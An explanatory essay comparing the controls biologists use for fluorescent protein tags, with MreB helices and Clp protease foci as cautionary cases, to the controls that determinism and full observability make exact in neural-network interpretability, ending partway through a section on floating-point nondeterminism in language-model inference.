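# Biological controls and neural networks: what determinism and full observability replace, and what they do not

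## What are biologists' tag controls for?

A control is a comparison condition in an experiment that rules out a specific alternative explanation of the result. When patients recover after taking a new drug, the drug may have cured them, or they may have been getting better anyway. Comparing them with a second group who take no drug separates these two explanations. Biologists rely heavily on controls because many of their instruments change the living thing they measure.

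Artificial neural networks, the trained programs behind present AI systems, raise a similar problem. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network gets from its input to its output, attach extra components to a network, replace parts of it or overwrite its internal values. Any of these changes may produce the pattern that the researcher then attributes to the network. But researchers can do two things with a network that they cannot do with a cell. They can run it again on the same input and, under suitable conditions, get the same numbers (determinism), and they can record every number it computes along the way (full observability). Some of the controls that biologists need then become calculations, while others remain just as necessary. Telling them apart requires knowing what each control is for. Protein tagging, in which biologists attach a glowing label to a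 molecule to see where it sits in a cell, is a good case to learn from because it has many controls and some well-documented failures.

### What a tag makes visible

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a working part of the cell. A bacterium such as *Escherichia coli* contains thousands of kinds of protein, nearly all of them colourless and far too small for a light microscope to pick out. Biologists make them visible with fluorescent proteins, which absorb light of one colour and emit another. The best known is the green fluorescent protein (GFP), which comes from a jellyfish. Others include yellow variants (YFP) and red ones such as mCherry. To tag a protein, a biologist joins the gene for the fluorescent protein to the gene for the protein of interest, and the cell builds both as a single chain, called a fusion. The tag can sit at the start of the chain (the N-terminus),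 at its end (the C-terminus) or in a loop between the two.

All the light that matters in the resulting image comes from the tag. The image shows where the fusion is, and the biologist infers from it where the ordinary protein would be in an unaltered cell. The protein emits no light in an unaltered cell, so the biologist has no second image, taken the same way, to compare with the first. The tag is also large, adding about 240 amino acids to a protein that often has only a few hundred. According to *Fluorescent protein and peptide tags alter condensate formation and dynamics*, such a tag can get in the way physically and change the protein's surface chemistry, and so alter its folding, partners, lifespan and location.

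### The controls, one at a time

A bright spot at one end of a cell may mean that the protein gathers there, but it can also have other causes. Each standard control rules out one of those other causes.

The simplest control is a batch of untagged cells, which the biologist prepares in the same way as the tagged cells and photographs with the same settings. Many natural components of cells glow faintly by themselves. If the untagged cells show the same bright spot, the tag did not produce it.

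A second batch of cells makes the tag alone. If the free tag gathers at the same spot as the tagged protein, the location is not evidence about the protein. *The role of the cytoskeletal proteins MreB and FtsZ in multicellular cyanobacteria* describes such a test. Free GFP spread evenly through the cell fluid of three kinds of filamentous bacteria and never formed a visible structure, so GFP alone could not account for any structure in cells with the tagged protein. The control also works for movement. Tanaka, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *Live imaging of bacterial actin MreBs from Spiroplasma causing helicity switching*, bleached the fluorescence at one end of a cell and timed its return. Free mCherry recovered to above 95% of its starting brightness within 10 seconds. When mCherry was fused to the protein MreB5, the brightness recovered to only about 30%, which points to MreB5 molecules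 that stay in place. A tag-alone control cannot catch a fault that arises only when tag and protein are joined, as happened in both of the famous failures described below.

Moving the tag to the other end of the protein tests whether the tag disrupted the end it was attached to. Some proteins have a stretch of amino acids at one end that directs them to a particular compartment of the cell. In one case, a GFP at the N-terminus covered the stretch that directs a protein to the mitochondria, which produce the cell's power. The fusion ended up in the cell fluid and the nucleus instead, which is also where free GFP goes. If the protein's location is the same with the tag at either end, damage to one end is unlikely to explain it. UMass Chan Medical School's *Fluorescent Protein Tags* (2026), a guide for working biologists, recommends building both versions. It also recommends repeating the experiment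 with fluorescent proteins from different evolutionary lineages, since unrelated tags differ in how readily they stick together and how they respond to acidity.

Rescue of function tests whether the tagged protein still works. The biologist deletes the natural gene, confirms that the cell now has a defect, supplies the tagged version and checks whether the defect goes away. If it does, this rules out the possibility that the image shows where broken protein accumulates. *Direct Membrane Binding by Bacterial Actin MreB* applied the same logic to altered rather than tagged proteins. *E. coli* cells without MreB, a protein they need to keep their rod shape, became rods again when given the complete protein, but stayed misshapen when given a version that lacked a short segment at the N-terminus. Rescue is a demanding test, but a small working fraction of the tagged protein might restore the cell's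 shape while the rest forms the structure seen in the image.

The amount of protein also matters, because a protein made in much larger amounts than usual may clump or overwhelm the machinery that carries it to its place. To control for expression level, biologists keep production near the natural amount, ideally by inserting the tag into the cell's own copy of the gene. The review *CRISPR Gene Tagging for Illuminating Endogenous Protein Dynamics* describes how gene editing now makes this routine for many proteins.

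Biologists can locate the untagged protein with an independent method, usually immunofluorescence. They fix the cells, killing and hardening them with chemicals, and then add dye-carrying antibodies that bind the native protein. If the images of the tagged and untagged protein agree, that suggests the tag did not create the pattern. However, fixation can also move proteins, so this control replaces one possible source of error with another.

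The last two controls are used throughout experimental biology. In a sham treatment, the subject goes through every step except the active one. Cells receive the carrier DNA without the tag, or the solvent without the drug, and an animal in a brain experiment has the surgery but no tissue is removed. This rules out the handling as the cause. (Compensation by the remaining tissue may further complicate experiments that do remove tissue.) Replicates, or repetitions of the whole experiment, rule out chance. They do not rule out a consistent bias, because a tag that misplaces a protein will misplace it in every repetition.

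### MreB and the helices that came with the tag

MreB is a bacterial relative of actin, the protein that forms much of the internal skeleton of animal cells. In the early 2000s, images of tagged MreB and its close relatives showed long helices winding around the inside of rod-shaped bacteria. The finding was appealing in theory because a helical cable just under the membrane could guide the machinery that builds the cell wall, as *Cell Cycle Machinery in Bacillus subtilis* recounts, and so directly explain how a bacterium becomes rod-shaped. Margolin (2012) recalls in *The Price of Tags in Protein Localization Studies* that "it was hard to believe that these strong patterns were not real."

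The helices had also passed a control, in which antibody staining of the native, untagged protein gave images that did not differ significantly from those of the tagged protein. Margolin writes that this is why nobody questioned the data from live cells.

Better imaging of movement raised the first doubts. In 2011 three groups reported short filaments or patches of MreB travelling around the circumference of the cell in both *E. coli* and *Bacillus subtilis*, instead of the long continuous cables that the helical model had led people to expect. The decisive test for the *E. coli* helices followed a year later. Swulius and Jensen (2012), in *The Helical MreB Cytoskeleton in Escherichia coli MC1000/pLE7 Is an Artifact*, used electron cryotomography, in which researchers freeze cells rapidly, photograph them with an electron microscope from many angles and compute a three-dimensional image.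 Protein filaments are visible in these images without a label, so Swulius and Jensen could view the tagged and untagged proteins by the same method, which light microscopy did not allow.

Swulius and Jensen compared three conditions. Cells whose MreB had YFP at the N-terminus contained extended helices and filaments. Cells that made the same amount of native MreB contained none, and neither did cells whose MreB carried mCherry in an internal loop. Because the amounts of tagged and native MreB matched in the first two conditions, overproduction does not explain the helices. Swulius and Jensen attribute them to the position of the tag. The mCherry condition supports this only in part, because it changed the kind of tag as well as its position, so YFP might cause helices wherever it is attached. The comparison with native MreB is still enough to establish that the N-terminal YFP fusion caused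 the helices.

Fixation may have moved the protein and made the antibodies seem to agree with the YFP tag. A row of separate patches near the edge of a very small cell can also look like the turns of a helix to someone who expects one, and Swulius and Jensen urged their colleagues to reconsider the many patchy images that had been interpreted as helices. Limited resolution cannot be the whole explanation, because even with an ordinary light microscope they could clearly distinguish the YFP helices from the patchy pattern of the loop-tagged protein. Expectation probably contributed too. An independent method protects against a tag artefact only to the extent that its own errors, and those of the person reading the image, are unrelated to the pattern in question.

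Margolin adds a reason why such mistakes last. Biologists had always suspected that tags could misplace proteins, but most of these suspicions stayed private because a paper that calls a published pattern an artefact needs extra proof, and failing to reproduce the pattern is not enough.

### Clp proteases and the two daughters

Proteases are enzymes that break down other proteins. For years biologists reported that the Clp proteases of bacteria gather into bright spots, or foci, often near the end of the cell or the site of division. *Localization of general and regulatory proteolysis in Bacillus subtilis cells* followed about 1,300 cells with GFP-tagged ClpP, one of the Clp proteins, through three independent time-lapse experiments. It found a focus in 70–80% of the cells at any given time and in 96% of dividing cells. The foci were too common to be due to chance, but every cell counted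 carried the tag, so the counts could not show whether foci would form without it.

Landgraf, Okumus and colleagues (2012), in *Segregation of Molecules at Cell Division Reveals Native Protein Localization*, found a way to learn where the untagged protease sits without seeing it. When a bacterium divides, each daughter inherits whatever lies in its half. Suppose the mother has 100 molecules of protease. If they are spread evenly and move independently, each daughter gets about 50, give or take 5. If they form a single cluster, one daughter gets all 100 and the other gets none. A cell with more protease breaks down its target protein faster, so clustering should produce sisters that break down the same protein at very different speeds. The comparison needs no label on the protease, so a biologist can make it in cells with the tag and in cells without it.

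In *E. coli*, native Clp proteases are spread uniformly through the cell, and the foci came from the tag. Landgraf and colleagues found that many common fluorescent proteins caused severe misplacement when fused to proteins that assemble from several identical copies. Fluorescent proteins tend to stick to one another slightly. This may not matter on a protein that works singly, but ClpP forms a barrel of fourteen copies, and a barrel with fourteen slightly sticky tags can bind to its neighbours at many points at once. Free tags would not show the problem. When the group retagged five other proteins with reported foci, using the least sticky fluorescent protein they had tested, the results suggested that those foci had also come from tags.

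The daughter-cell comparison alone would miss clusters that are split evenly between the daughters, such as one at each end of the mother. It also settles the matter only for the species tested. In 2019 *Staphylococcus aureus ClpX localizes at the division septum* again reported single foci, this time of a YFP-tagged partner of ClpP in a spherical bacterium, and noted that the signal seemed to be present in only one of the two daughters. Both a real cluster and one caused by the tag would produce this pattern. Measuring the activity of the untagged protein in both daughters would distinguish them.

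### How often tags mislead

MreB and Clp are famous because they went wrong, so they are weak evidence of how a typical tag behaves. In a more systematic survey, researchers tagged 567 proteins with GFP at each end in turn. For 340 of them (60%), both versions went to the correct place. Another 219 localised differently depending on which end was tagged. Of these, 120 were correct only with the tag at the C-terminus and 99 only with the tag at the N-terminus. The remaining 8 gave no detectable signal. A laboratory that always used the C-terminus would have been right for 460 of the 567 proteins (81%), and one that always used the N-terminus for 439 (77%). Either laboratory would have had to try both ends to learn which proteins were in doubt.

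Stadler and colleagues reached a similar figure in *Immunofluorescence and fluorescent-protein tagging show high correlation for protein localization* (2013). They compared tagged proteins in live cells with antibody staining in fixed cells for more than 500 human proteins, and the two methods gave the same distribution for 80%. They conclude that both methods are reliable and work best in combination. That seems fair for their question, which was what compartment of the cell a protein occupies. But both methods can give the same wrong answer, and in 2010 MreB would have counted as a case where they agreed. These surveys also didn't test finer distinctions, such as whether a protein forms a helix or a row of patches within one compartment, and the error rate for those could well be higher.

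Sometimes no position works. Tanaka and colleagues had transferred two MreB proteins from *Spiroplasma*, a bacterium that swims by switching the handedness of its helical body, into a minimal synthetic cell that cannot otherwise move. The cells still moved when one of the proteins, MreB5, carried the fluorescent protein mCherry in an internal loop. For the other, MreB4, they report fusions at 16 different positions, all of which left the cells immotile, with one slight exception. When they used a tag of 12 amino acids instead of a whole fluorescent protein, and inserted it at the site that corresponds to the successful one in MreB5, 5 cells out of about 500 moved. In the paper's comparison strain, where MreB4 carried no tag, about 37% did. The mCherry-tagged MreB4 still glowed in almost every cell, so without the test of function the images would have looked like a success.

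### The same worry in a neural network

A neural network is a long calculation done in steps called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by fixed coefficients called weights, adds the products in various combinations and applies a simple nonlinear rule, such as replacing negative results with zero. It then passes the results to the next layer. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The numbers the layers compute for a particular input are called activations. In a language model, the input is text divided into short units. Each unit enters as a list of numbers, and dozens of layers revise these lists before the last layer produces a probability for every possible next unit. One complete run from input to output is called a forward pass.

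A toy network shows what can go wrong. It takes two inputs, *x* and *y*, and computes two activations. Activation *a* is the larger of *x* − *y* and zero, and *b* is the larger of *x* + *y* and zero. The output is 2*a* + *b*. For *x* = 2 and *y* = 1, the activations are 1 and 3, and the output is 5. This is the untouched run, which has no instrument attached and corresponds to the untagged cell. An instrument is anything the researcher adds to measure or test something. Distortion is any difference between the run with the instrument and the untouched run on the same input.

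Some instruments only read a network's activations. The researcher copies the activations and analyses the copy, often with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input from them. In the toy network, the probe receives 1 and 3, and the output is still 5. No fluorescent tag works like this. The nearest equivalent in biology is the electron microscope that let Swulius and Jensen see native filaments, and even that required frozen cells. Reading can still mislead, because a classifier may pick up information that the network never uses, but the error is then in the interpretation, and the run is unchanged.

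Other instruments replace part of the network with a reconstruction. The main example is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small trained network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that single directions will be easier to understand than single activations. When a researcher feeds the reconstruction back into the network, the later layers compute from it instead of the original activations. If the reconstruction turns 1 and 3 into 0.9 and 3, the toy network's output falls from 5 to 4.8. Of the three kinds of instrument, this one is closest to a protein tag, because an altered version replaces the original and everything downstream depends on it. Unlike the biologist, the researcher can also run the original and measure the distortion in the output, which here is exactly 0.2.

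The third kind is an intervention, in which the researcher deliberately overwrites some activations and lets the rest of the network compute from the new values. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by setting it to zero, and activation patching inserts activations recorded on another input. Both resemble deleting a gene or giving a drug more than adding a tag. Setting *a* to zero lowers the toy network's output from 5 to 3. That difference of 2 also counts as distortion, but here it is what the researcher wants to measure. If the output stayed at 5, that would suggest that *a* had no effect on the output for this input.

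## Which controls become exact computations in a neural network?

A biologist cannot observe the same cell both with and without a tag, so to find the tag's effect they must compare that cell with others, which differ from it in many ways. Statisticians call the results with and without the tag the cell's potential outcomes. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) presents such data as a table with question marks for the unobserved outcomes, and describes causal inference as filling them in.

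With a neural network, a second run on the same input supplies the missing entry. This works if a fixed input and a fixed intervention determine all the activations and the output, a condition stated in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026). Chance then enters only when the researcher samples the inputs or the interventions. Real computers meet this condition only with some care, because rounding can differ from run to run. When they do meet it, the researcher can find the effect of an instrument on one input by subtracting the result of one run from that of the other.

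*The Hydra Effect* (2023) uses a notation for this from the study of causation, in which *Y*(*u* | do(*Z* = *z*′)) is the output *Y* on input *u* when the researcher sets activation *Z* to *z*′. In the toy network, whose output is 2*a* + *b*, the earlier ablation is do(*a* = 0), and its effect was −2.

### The untagged comparison becomes a subtraction

Let *f*(*x*) be the output of the untouched run on input *x*, and *g*(*x*) the output on the same input with the instrument attached. The distortion on that input is

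*d*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) − *f*(*x*).

The toy network's reconstruction turned an activation of 1 into 0.9, which gives *d* = −0.2. The subtraction replaces the comparison with untagged cells. It also replaces moving a tag to the other end of a protein, since the researcher no longer has to infer damage from a second position.

A language model outputs a whole list of probabilities, and researchers usually want a single number for how far one list is from another. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the untouched run gives option *i* the probability *pᵢ*, and the run with the instrument gives it *qᵢ*, then

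KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *pᵢ* ln(*pᵢ* / *qᵢ*).

The divergence is zero if the two lists are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Suppose there are three options, with probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) in the untouched run and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) with the instrument. The first option contributes 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.6), about 0.108. The second contributes 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3), about −0.081, and the third contributes nothing, so the total is about 0.027 nats. The first option is still the most likely, so a researcher who recorded only the model's top choice would see no change. Swapping the two lists changes the divergence to about 0.029 nats.

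Researchers can also cancel a distortion once they have measured it. In the toy example, adding the missing 0.1 back to the first activation would return the output to exactly 5. Sparse autoencoders and similar replacements allow the same correction on any single input. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, object that such patches partly defeat the purpose, which was to reproduce the underlying model's mechanism. The objection seems right, because the corrected run gives the right output partly through a term that nobody has explained. The size of that term is worth reporting alongside the output.

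### Shams, side effects and doses

Researchers usually intervene in a network by attaching a hook, a short piece of code that runs when the calculation reaches a chosen point. The hook receives the activations at that point and returns either the same values or new ones. A sham hook returns the activations unchanged. The rest of the run is the same as in the real experiment, so the output must match that of a run without the hook to the last digit. Any difference comes from the code used to intervene, which may, for instance, have converted the numbers to a less precise format.

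A sham group of animals shows a range of results, and the biologist has to judge whether the treated animals fall outside it. A sham hook should change the network's output by exactly zero. But a hook that the software never calls would pass this test too, so the researcher also needs a positive control, an edit so large that the output must change. Setting *a* to 100 in the toy network should raise the output from 5 to 203, and if the output stays at 5, the hook is not connected.

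*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), the closest published work to this sham test, compares whole models by their answers. It includes a null test on two samples of the same model, where no true difference exists. Sampled answers vary, so such a test has to establish how large a difference chance alone can produce, whereas chance produces no difference inside a deterministic run.

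Biologists can find off-target effects, the unintended consequences of a treatment, only where they look for them. A researcher with a network can record every activation with and without the intervention and list all those that differ. In the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, each of the 12 layers outputs 768 numbers per unit of text. Comparing these outputs for a text of 100 units takes 921,600 subtractions, which is trivial for a computer. Any difference in activations computed before the intervention indicates a mistake in the set-up, because the intervention cannot affect them.

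The list of effects is complete but may not be informative. A change in one layer usually alters almost everything after it, at least slightly, and many of these effects may cancel out before the output. The researcher still has to decide which of several hundred thousand effects matter.

In a neural network, dose is a number the researcher chooses. The amount of a drug that reaches each cell varies, as does the amount of a tagged protein each cell makes, but software multiplies an activation by exactly the factor it is given. If the researcher multiplies *a* by *α*, the toy network's output for *x* = 2 and *y* = 1 is 2*α* + 3. Setting *α* = 1 leaves *a* unchanged, so it serves as the sham control. The output is 3 at *α* = 0, 4 at *α* = 0.5, 5 at *α* = 1 and 7 at *α* = 2.

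The response is not always so regular. With *x* = 1 and *y* = 3, *x* − *y* is −2, so *a* is 0 and the output is 4. Adding 1 to *x* − *y* has no effect because the result is still negative. Adding 3 makes *a* equal to 1 and the output 6. A researcher who tried only the smaller dose would wrongly conclude that this part of the network has no influence on the output. Very large doses carry the opposite risk, because they may push the network into states that no ordinary input produces and activate a hidden pathway.

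A read-only probe needs none of these precautions, because *d*(*x*) is zero for every input. The researcher also doesn't need an independent way to see the original, as biologists needed antibodies to see the untagged protein, because the researcher recorded the original itself. The result can still be misinterpreted. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare a probe to a device that reads the ripples after someone throws block letters into a pond. The device might recover the word, but that would not mean the pond represents it. To learn whether a network uses the information that a probe finds, the researcher has to intervene.

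### Replicates and the choice of inputs

Repeating an experiment on cells averages out chance variation, but repeating a deterministic run of a network only gives the same numbers again. Variation comes from changing the input, and comparing a network's runs on different inputs is much more precise than comparing two groups of cells.

Suppose a researcher runs *n* inputs through the untouched network and *n* different inputs through the network with the instrument, then compares the two averages. If outputs vary between inputs with a standard deviation of *σ* in both groups, the standard error of the estimated effect is

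*σ*√(2/*n*).

Now suppose the researcher runs the same *n* inputs both ways and averages the differences. The standard error becomes

*s*_d/√*n*,

where *s*_d is the standard deviation of the differences. Large variation between inputs no longer matters, because each input serves as its own control.

If *n* = 100, the outputs have a standard deviation of 10, and the instrument's effect has a standard deviation of 0.5, then the two-group estimate has a standard error of about 1.41 and the paired estimate has one of 0.05. An average shift of 0.2 would be clear in the paired estimate but indistinguishable from noise in the two-group estimate. To match the paired precision, the two-group design would need 80,000 inputs in each group.

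The same arithmetic applies when two language models answer the same test questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends pairing wherever practicable and calls the gain in precision "free", because scores on the same questions tend to rise and fall together even for unrelated models. The gain grows with the correlation between the scores, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) notes that perfect correlation can reduce the paired variance to zero. A network's scores with and without a small instrument attached will usually be far more closely correlated than the scores of two separate models.

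The average difference is exact for the inputs the researcher ran, and its standard error measures only how well those inputs represent others. The standard error is too small if the inputs come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage or several paraphrases of one question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* therefore resamples whole questions instead of single paraphrases. A precise result for one network is also weak evidence about another. Researchers need several trained networks to support a claim about what training generally produces, just as biologists need several animals.

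Averaging can also hide effects that are clear in the individual differences. In the toy network, when *x* = 3 and *y* = 1, *a* is 2 and the output is 8. When *x* = 1 and *y* = 1, *a* is 0 and the output is 2. Researchers often ablate a component by setting it to its average, which for *a* is 1 over these two inputs. This changes the outputs to 6 and 4. The first falls by 2 and the second rises by 2, so the average change is zero. Because the output is linear in *a*, replacing *a* with its average never changes the average output, however important *a* is.

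The average absolute change is 2, which reveals the effect. KL divergence is never negative, so its values cannot cancel this way, but averaging can still hide a large effect on a few inputs. If an instrument has no effect on 999 inputs and produces a divergence of 2 nats on one, the average is 0.002 nats. The simplest protection is to keep the per-input differences and report their spread and largest values along with the mean.

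### The controls side by side

Two of the biological controls, rescue of function and the tag-alone control, do not reduce to a single subtraction. In the close equivalent of rescue, the researcher removes part of a network, installs a substitute and measures how much of the performance returns. The measurement is exact for the inputs tested, but a substitute can restore the output without working as the original did. The tag-alone control needs an added signal that lacks the supposed content, and the researcher has to judge which signal makes a fair comparison, because software cannot determine this.

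| Control in biology | Disappears | Becomes a calculation | Remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untagged cells | The separate comparison group | Difference between two runs on one input | Choosing the inputs |
| Independent method for the untagged protein | Distortion from looking, if the probe only reads | Direct record of the original activations | Finding out whether the network uses what the probe finds |
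| Tag at the other end | Guessing at damage from a second position | Size of the distortion | Deciding how much distortion is acceptable |
| Sham treatment | Variation among sham subjects | Hook that returns the same values; difference must be zero | Confirming that the hook is connected |
| Search for off-target effects | Effects in places nobody looked | List of every changed activation | Deciding which changes matter |
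| Expression level or dose | Doubt about the amount delivered | Output at each scaling factor | Staying within the range of ordinary inputs |
| Replicates | Repeats of the same run | Standard error across inputs | Testing more inputs and other trained networks |
| Rescue of function | Doubt about how much function returned | Performance with the substitute installed | Whether the substitute works as the original did |
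| Tag alone | Nothing | Effect of the comparison signal | Choosing a fair signal |

### Olah's comparison with neuroscience

Chris Olah, who researches neural network interpretability, made the general case for these advantages in the essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). Neuroscientists can record only a limited number of neurons, with limited control over which ones, and for a limited number of stimuli. Olah can record how every neuron in a network responds to millions of images, with no measurement noise, and the neurons are unchanged when he returns to them later. He can also read all of the network's weights. Mapping which neurons connect in a brain is hard, and even a complete map would not show how strong each connection is or whether it excites or inhibits.

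Image-recognition networks reuse the same weights at every position in the picture, which greatly reduces the number of distinct neurons to study. Olah estimates that the early visual part of one such network, InceptionV1, has about 1,000 neurons, compared with about 150 million in the first visual area of the human brain. Researchers in different places can also examine the same neuron. Olah and collaborators all know neuron 4c:447 in InceptionV1 as a car detector, whereas a neuroscientist who reports an interesting neuron usually loses access to it before long.

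Researchers can also easily switch neurons off, set them to chosen values or edit single connections. Olah mentions one group that rebuilt a large part of a network from scratch and spliced it into the model. Researchers can start from random noise and adjust the image until it strongly activates a neuron. Whatever appears in the image is there because it raised the activation, although the result also depends on the constraints the researcher sets.

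Olah argues convincingly that observations and interventions on a network require fewer resources, are cleaner and are easier to share than those on a brain. This does not settle how many of them a researcher needs, and Olah calls reading algorithms off the weights "tricky".

### Cheap comparisons and long searches

Some cognitive scientists have gone further, concluding that networks should be much easier to reverse-engineer than brains because researchers can observe and perturb every part. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) tested this idea mathematically in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*. They studied a common goal of interpretability research, finding a circuit, which is a subset of neurons that produces some behaviour of the network. Their first problem is to decide, given a network with all its weights, an input and a number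 *u*, whether some circuit of at most *u* neurons gives the same output as the whole network on that input. In their second problem, the circuit must match the network on every possible input.

Testing one candidate circuit on one input takes two runs. But a network of 100 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰ subsets, about 10³⁰, and a computer that tested a billion of them per second would need roughly 40 trillion years. A clever method can sometimes skip nearly all the candidates, but Adolfi and colleagues proved that no method can do so quickly for every network unless P = NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class for which it can check a proposed solution that fast. Most computer scientists believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

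The proof builds a network from another hard problem, deciding whether a group of people contains *k* who all know one another. The network has an input neuron, a neuron for each person, a neuron for each pair who know each other, and an output neuron. A pair's neuron switches on only if both people's neurons are on, and the output neuron switches on only if at least *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs are on. For *k* = 3, the output needs three pairs. Three pairs involve only three people if those three all know one another, and at least four people otherwise. So, provided the group has at least three such pairs, a circuit of eight neurons (input, output, three people and three pairs) can reproduce the output if and only if three people in the group all know one another. A fast method for finding small circuits would therefore solve the acquaintance problem quickly for every *k*, and no such method is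 known. The network has only four layers, so finding small circuits is hard even in shallow networks.

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) extended the analysis to many more questions. It is also hard, in the same sense, to find a small set of neurons whose ablation changes the output on one input, or a small set that carries a behaviour over when the researcher patches in its activations from another input. Finding a circuit that works on every input is harder still, because even checking a candidate means considering every input. A control checks one specific explanation that the researcher already has. Determinism makes that check exact, and the check takes little compute, but determinism helps far less with finding the explanation.

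Ramaswamy (2019), in *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding*, had reached a parallel result for brains. The number of experiments needed to answer any of six basic questions about which neurons are sufficient or necessary for a behaviour can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if the wiring is known, again unless P = NP. Ramaswamy also estimated that most of the animals considered have more neurons than seconds of life, so at one experiment per second nobody could silence each neuron even once. In an artificial network of 10,000 neurons, by contrast, a researcher can ablate every neuron singly in 10,000 runs and every pair in about 50 million. The advantage that Olah describes is therefore large, but it shrinks quickly for larger sets of neurons, since testing every set of three would take about 170 billion runs.

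Adolfi and colleagues conclude that the value of full observability and perturbability "might be overstated and/or a distraction". Their proofs support this conclusion for searches that guarantee the smallest possible circuit, but it seems too harsh for controls, because a control may need only two runs.

### What one-at-a-time ablation can miss

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example that shows why single ablations are not enough. A small network has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each 0 or 1, and six components. One component carries *x*₂, two carry *x*₁, two are on only when *x*₁ and *x*₂ differ, and one is always off. The output is 1 if an odd number of components are on. The two matching pairs cancel out, so the output always equals *x*₂, and the component carrying *x*₂ would be enough on its own.

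Removing any one of the first five components nevertheless changes the output on some input, so a researcher who ablated them one at a time, even with perfect measurements, would conclude that the network needs all five. But removing two matching components together doesn't change the output on any input.

Hadad and colleagues distinguish several grades of minimal circuit. The weakest guarantees only that the circuit contains at least one component whose removal breaks it. Researchers can find such a circuit quickly by choosing an order in which to remove the components. The whole network reproduces the behaviour and the empty one does not, so at some point removing one more component must break the behaviour. A binary search finds such a point in about 14 tests for 10,000 components. The circuit may still contain many components that do nothing. A stricter grade requires every single removal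 to break the circuit, and the number of tests needed to find one can grow with the square of the number of components. As the example shows, even this grade can leave five components where one would be enough.

If adding components to a working circuit never breaks it, one pass through the list of components guarantees that no group of them is superfluous. The example lacks this property, and ordinary tests on sampled inputs do not guarantee that a circuit has it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) does not require a minimal circuit, so it avoids this problem. That is reasonable when the purpose is to compare networks rather than to find the shortest explanation.

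### Worst cases, approximations and untested inputs

The hardness results show that, in the worst case, no fast general method works on every network, and their proofs use networks built to be hard. A trained network might have a structure that makes its circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but judge that the evidence so far is against it, since existing methods often disagree with one another or find circuits that do not reproduce the behaviour. That evidence is at most suggestive, because a poor method can fail on an easy problem. If a network has many circuits for the same behaviour, finding one could be easier, but the researcher would be left with several competing explanations.

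Finding a circuit close to the smallest sufficient one can also be hard. Adolfi and colleagues ruled out fast methods that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the minimum, or within any percentage of it that the researcher chooses. Under standard assumptions, they also ruled out fast methods that are right in all but a few cases or with high probability. Ruling out arbitrarily close approximation does not by itself exclude a guarantee of, say, at most twice the minimum size. The results also leave room for methods that often work well without any guarantee. For a single input, researchers can translate the search into a standard logic problem for which good practical solvers exist. Researchers do not yet know whether accepting a circuit whose output is only roughly right would make the search easier, or how hard it is to find a circuit of any size from which nothing can be removed.

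Proof can replace approximation for inputs that nobody has run, but it takes more computing time. Hadad and colleagues searched for circuits in small image-recognition networks, either by testing each circuit on sampled inputs or by using verification software to prove that its output stayed within a set tolerance of the network's for every small change to those inputs. Of the circuits that passed the sampled tests, only between 9.5% and 46.5% stayed within the tolerance for all of these changes, depending on the data. The proved circuits all did, and they were only slightly larger. On one standard set of images, the average search took about 50 minutes with proof and a quarter of a second with sampling.

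For language models, such proofs so far cover only pieces of the network. Ladner and Althoff bounded the error that a replacement could make in any single activation when words in a sentence were swapped for synonyms. For a sparse autoencoder at layer 1 of GPT-2, the bound was below 1, which is comparable to the changes that the synonyms caused in the model. The bounds were larger at later layers, though retraining the autoencoder at layer 6 with verification in mind cut the bound there by about 90%. Each bound applies to one layer because the software cannot yet propagate a whole set of altered sentences through the full model.

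## When is a second run really the same run?

To measure an instrument's distortion, a researcher subtracts the untouched run from the run with the instrument and attributes the whole difference to the instrument. This is valid only if two untouched runs would have given the same numbers. Commercial language models often give different answers to the same question, even with all deliberate randomness turned off, although in theory a network with fixed weights is a fixed mathematical function and must give the same output each time.

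### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent for the scale. Because the computer rounds after each addition, the order of the additions can change the total. In the usual 64-bit format,

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1.

Near 10²⁰, the numbers this format can represent are 16,384 apart. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ therefore has no effect, and subtracting 10²⁰ then gives 0. In the second sum, the large numbers cancel before 0.1 is added.

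Language models usually run in 16-bit formats such as bfloat16, which keeps only two or three decimal digits. A single activation may be the sum of thousands of products. Even with 64 bits, the order of addition can matter a good deal. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a short program adds the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different totals, although the exact sum is zero.

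### What changes the order

If exactly the same requests reach a language model together, it computes exactly the same numbers. Most language models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that divide a long sum among many small processors. A model's forward pass typically contains no atomic additions, which add the processors' partial sums in the unpredictable order they arrive. So that order usually doesn't explain why answers vary, although it is a popular explanation. When Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit.

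The variation comes from which requests arrive together. Servers process requests in groups, called batches, to keep the chip busy. The small programs that carry out each operation on the GPU, called kernels, divide the work differently for different batch sizes. In a large batch, each processor can compute a whole sum. In a small batch, that would leave many processors idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several of them and combines the parts. A kernel may add the same 1,000 numbers as one running total or as four subtotals of 250, and rounding can make the results differ.

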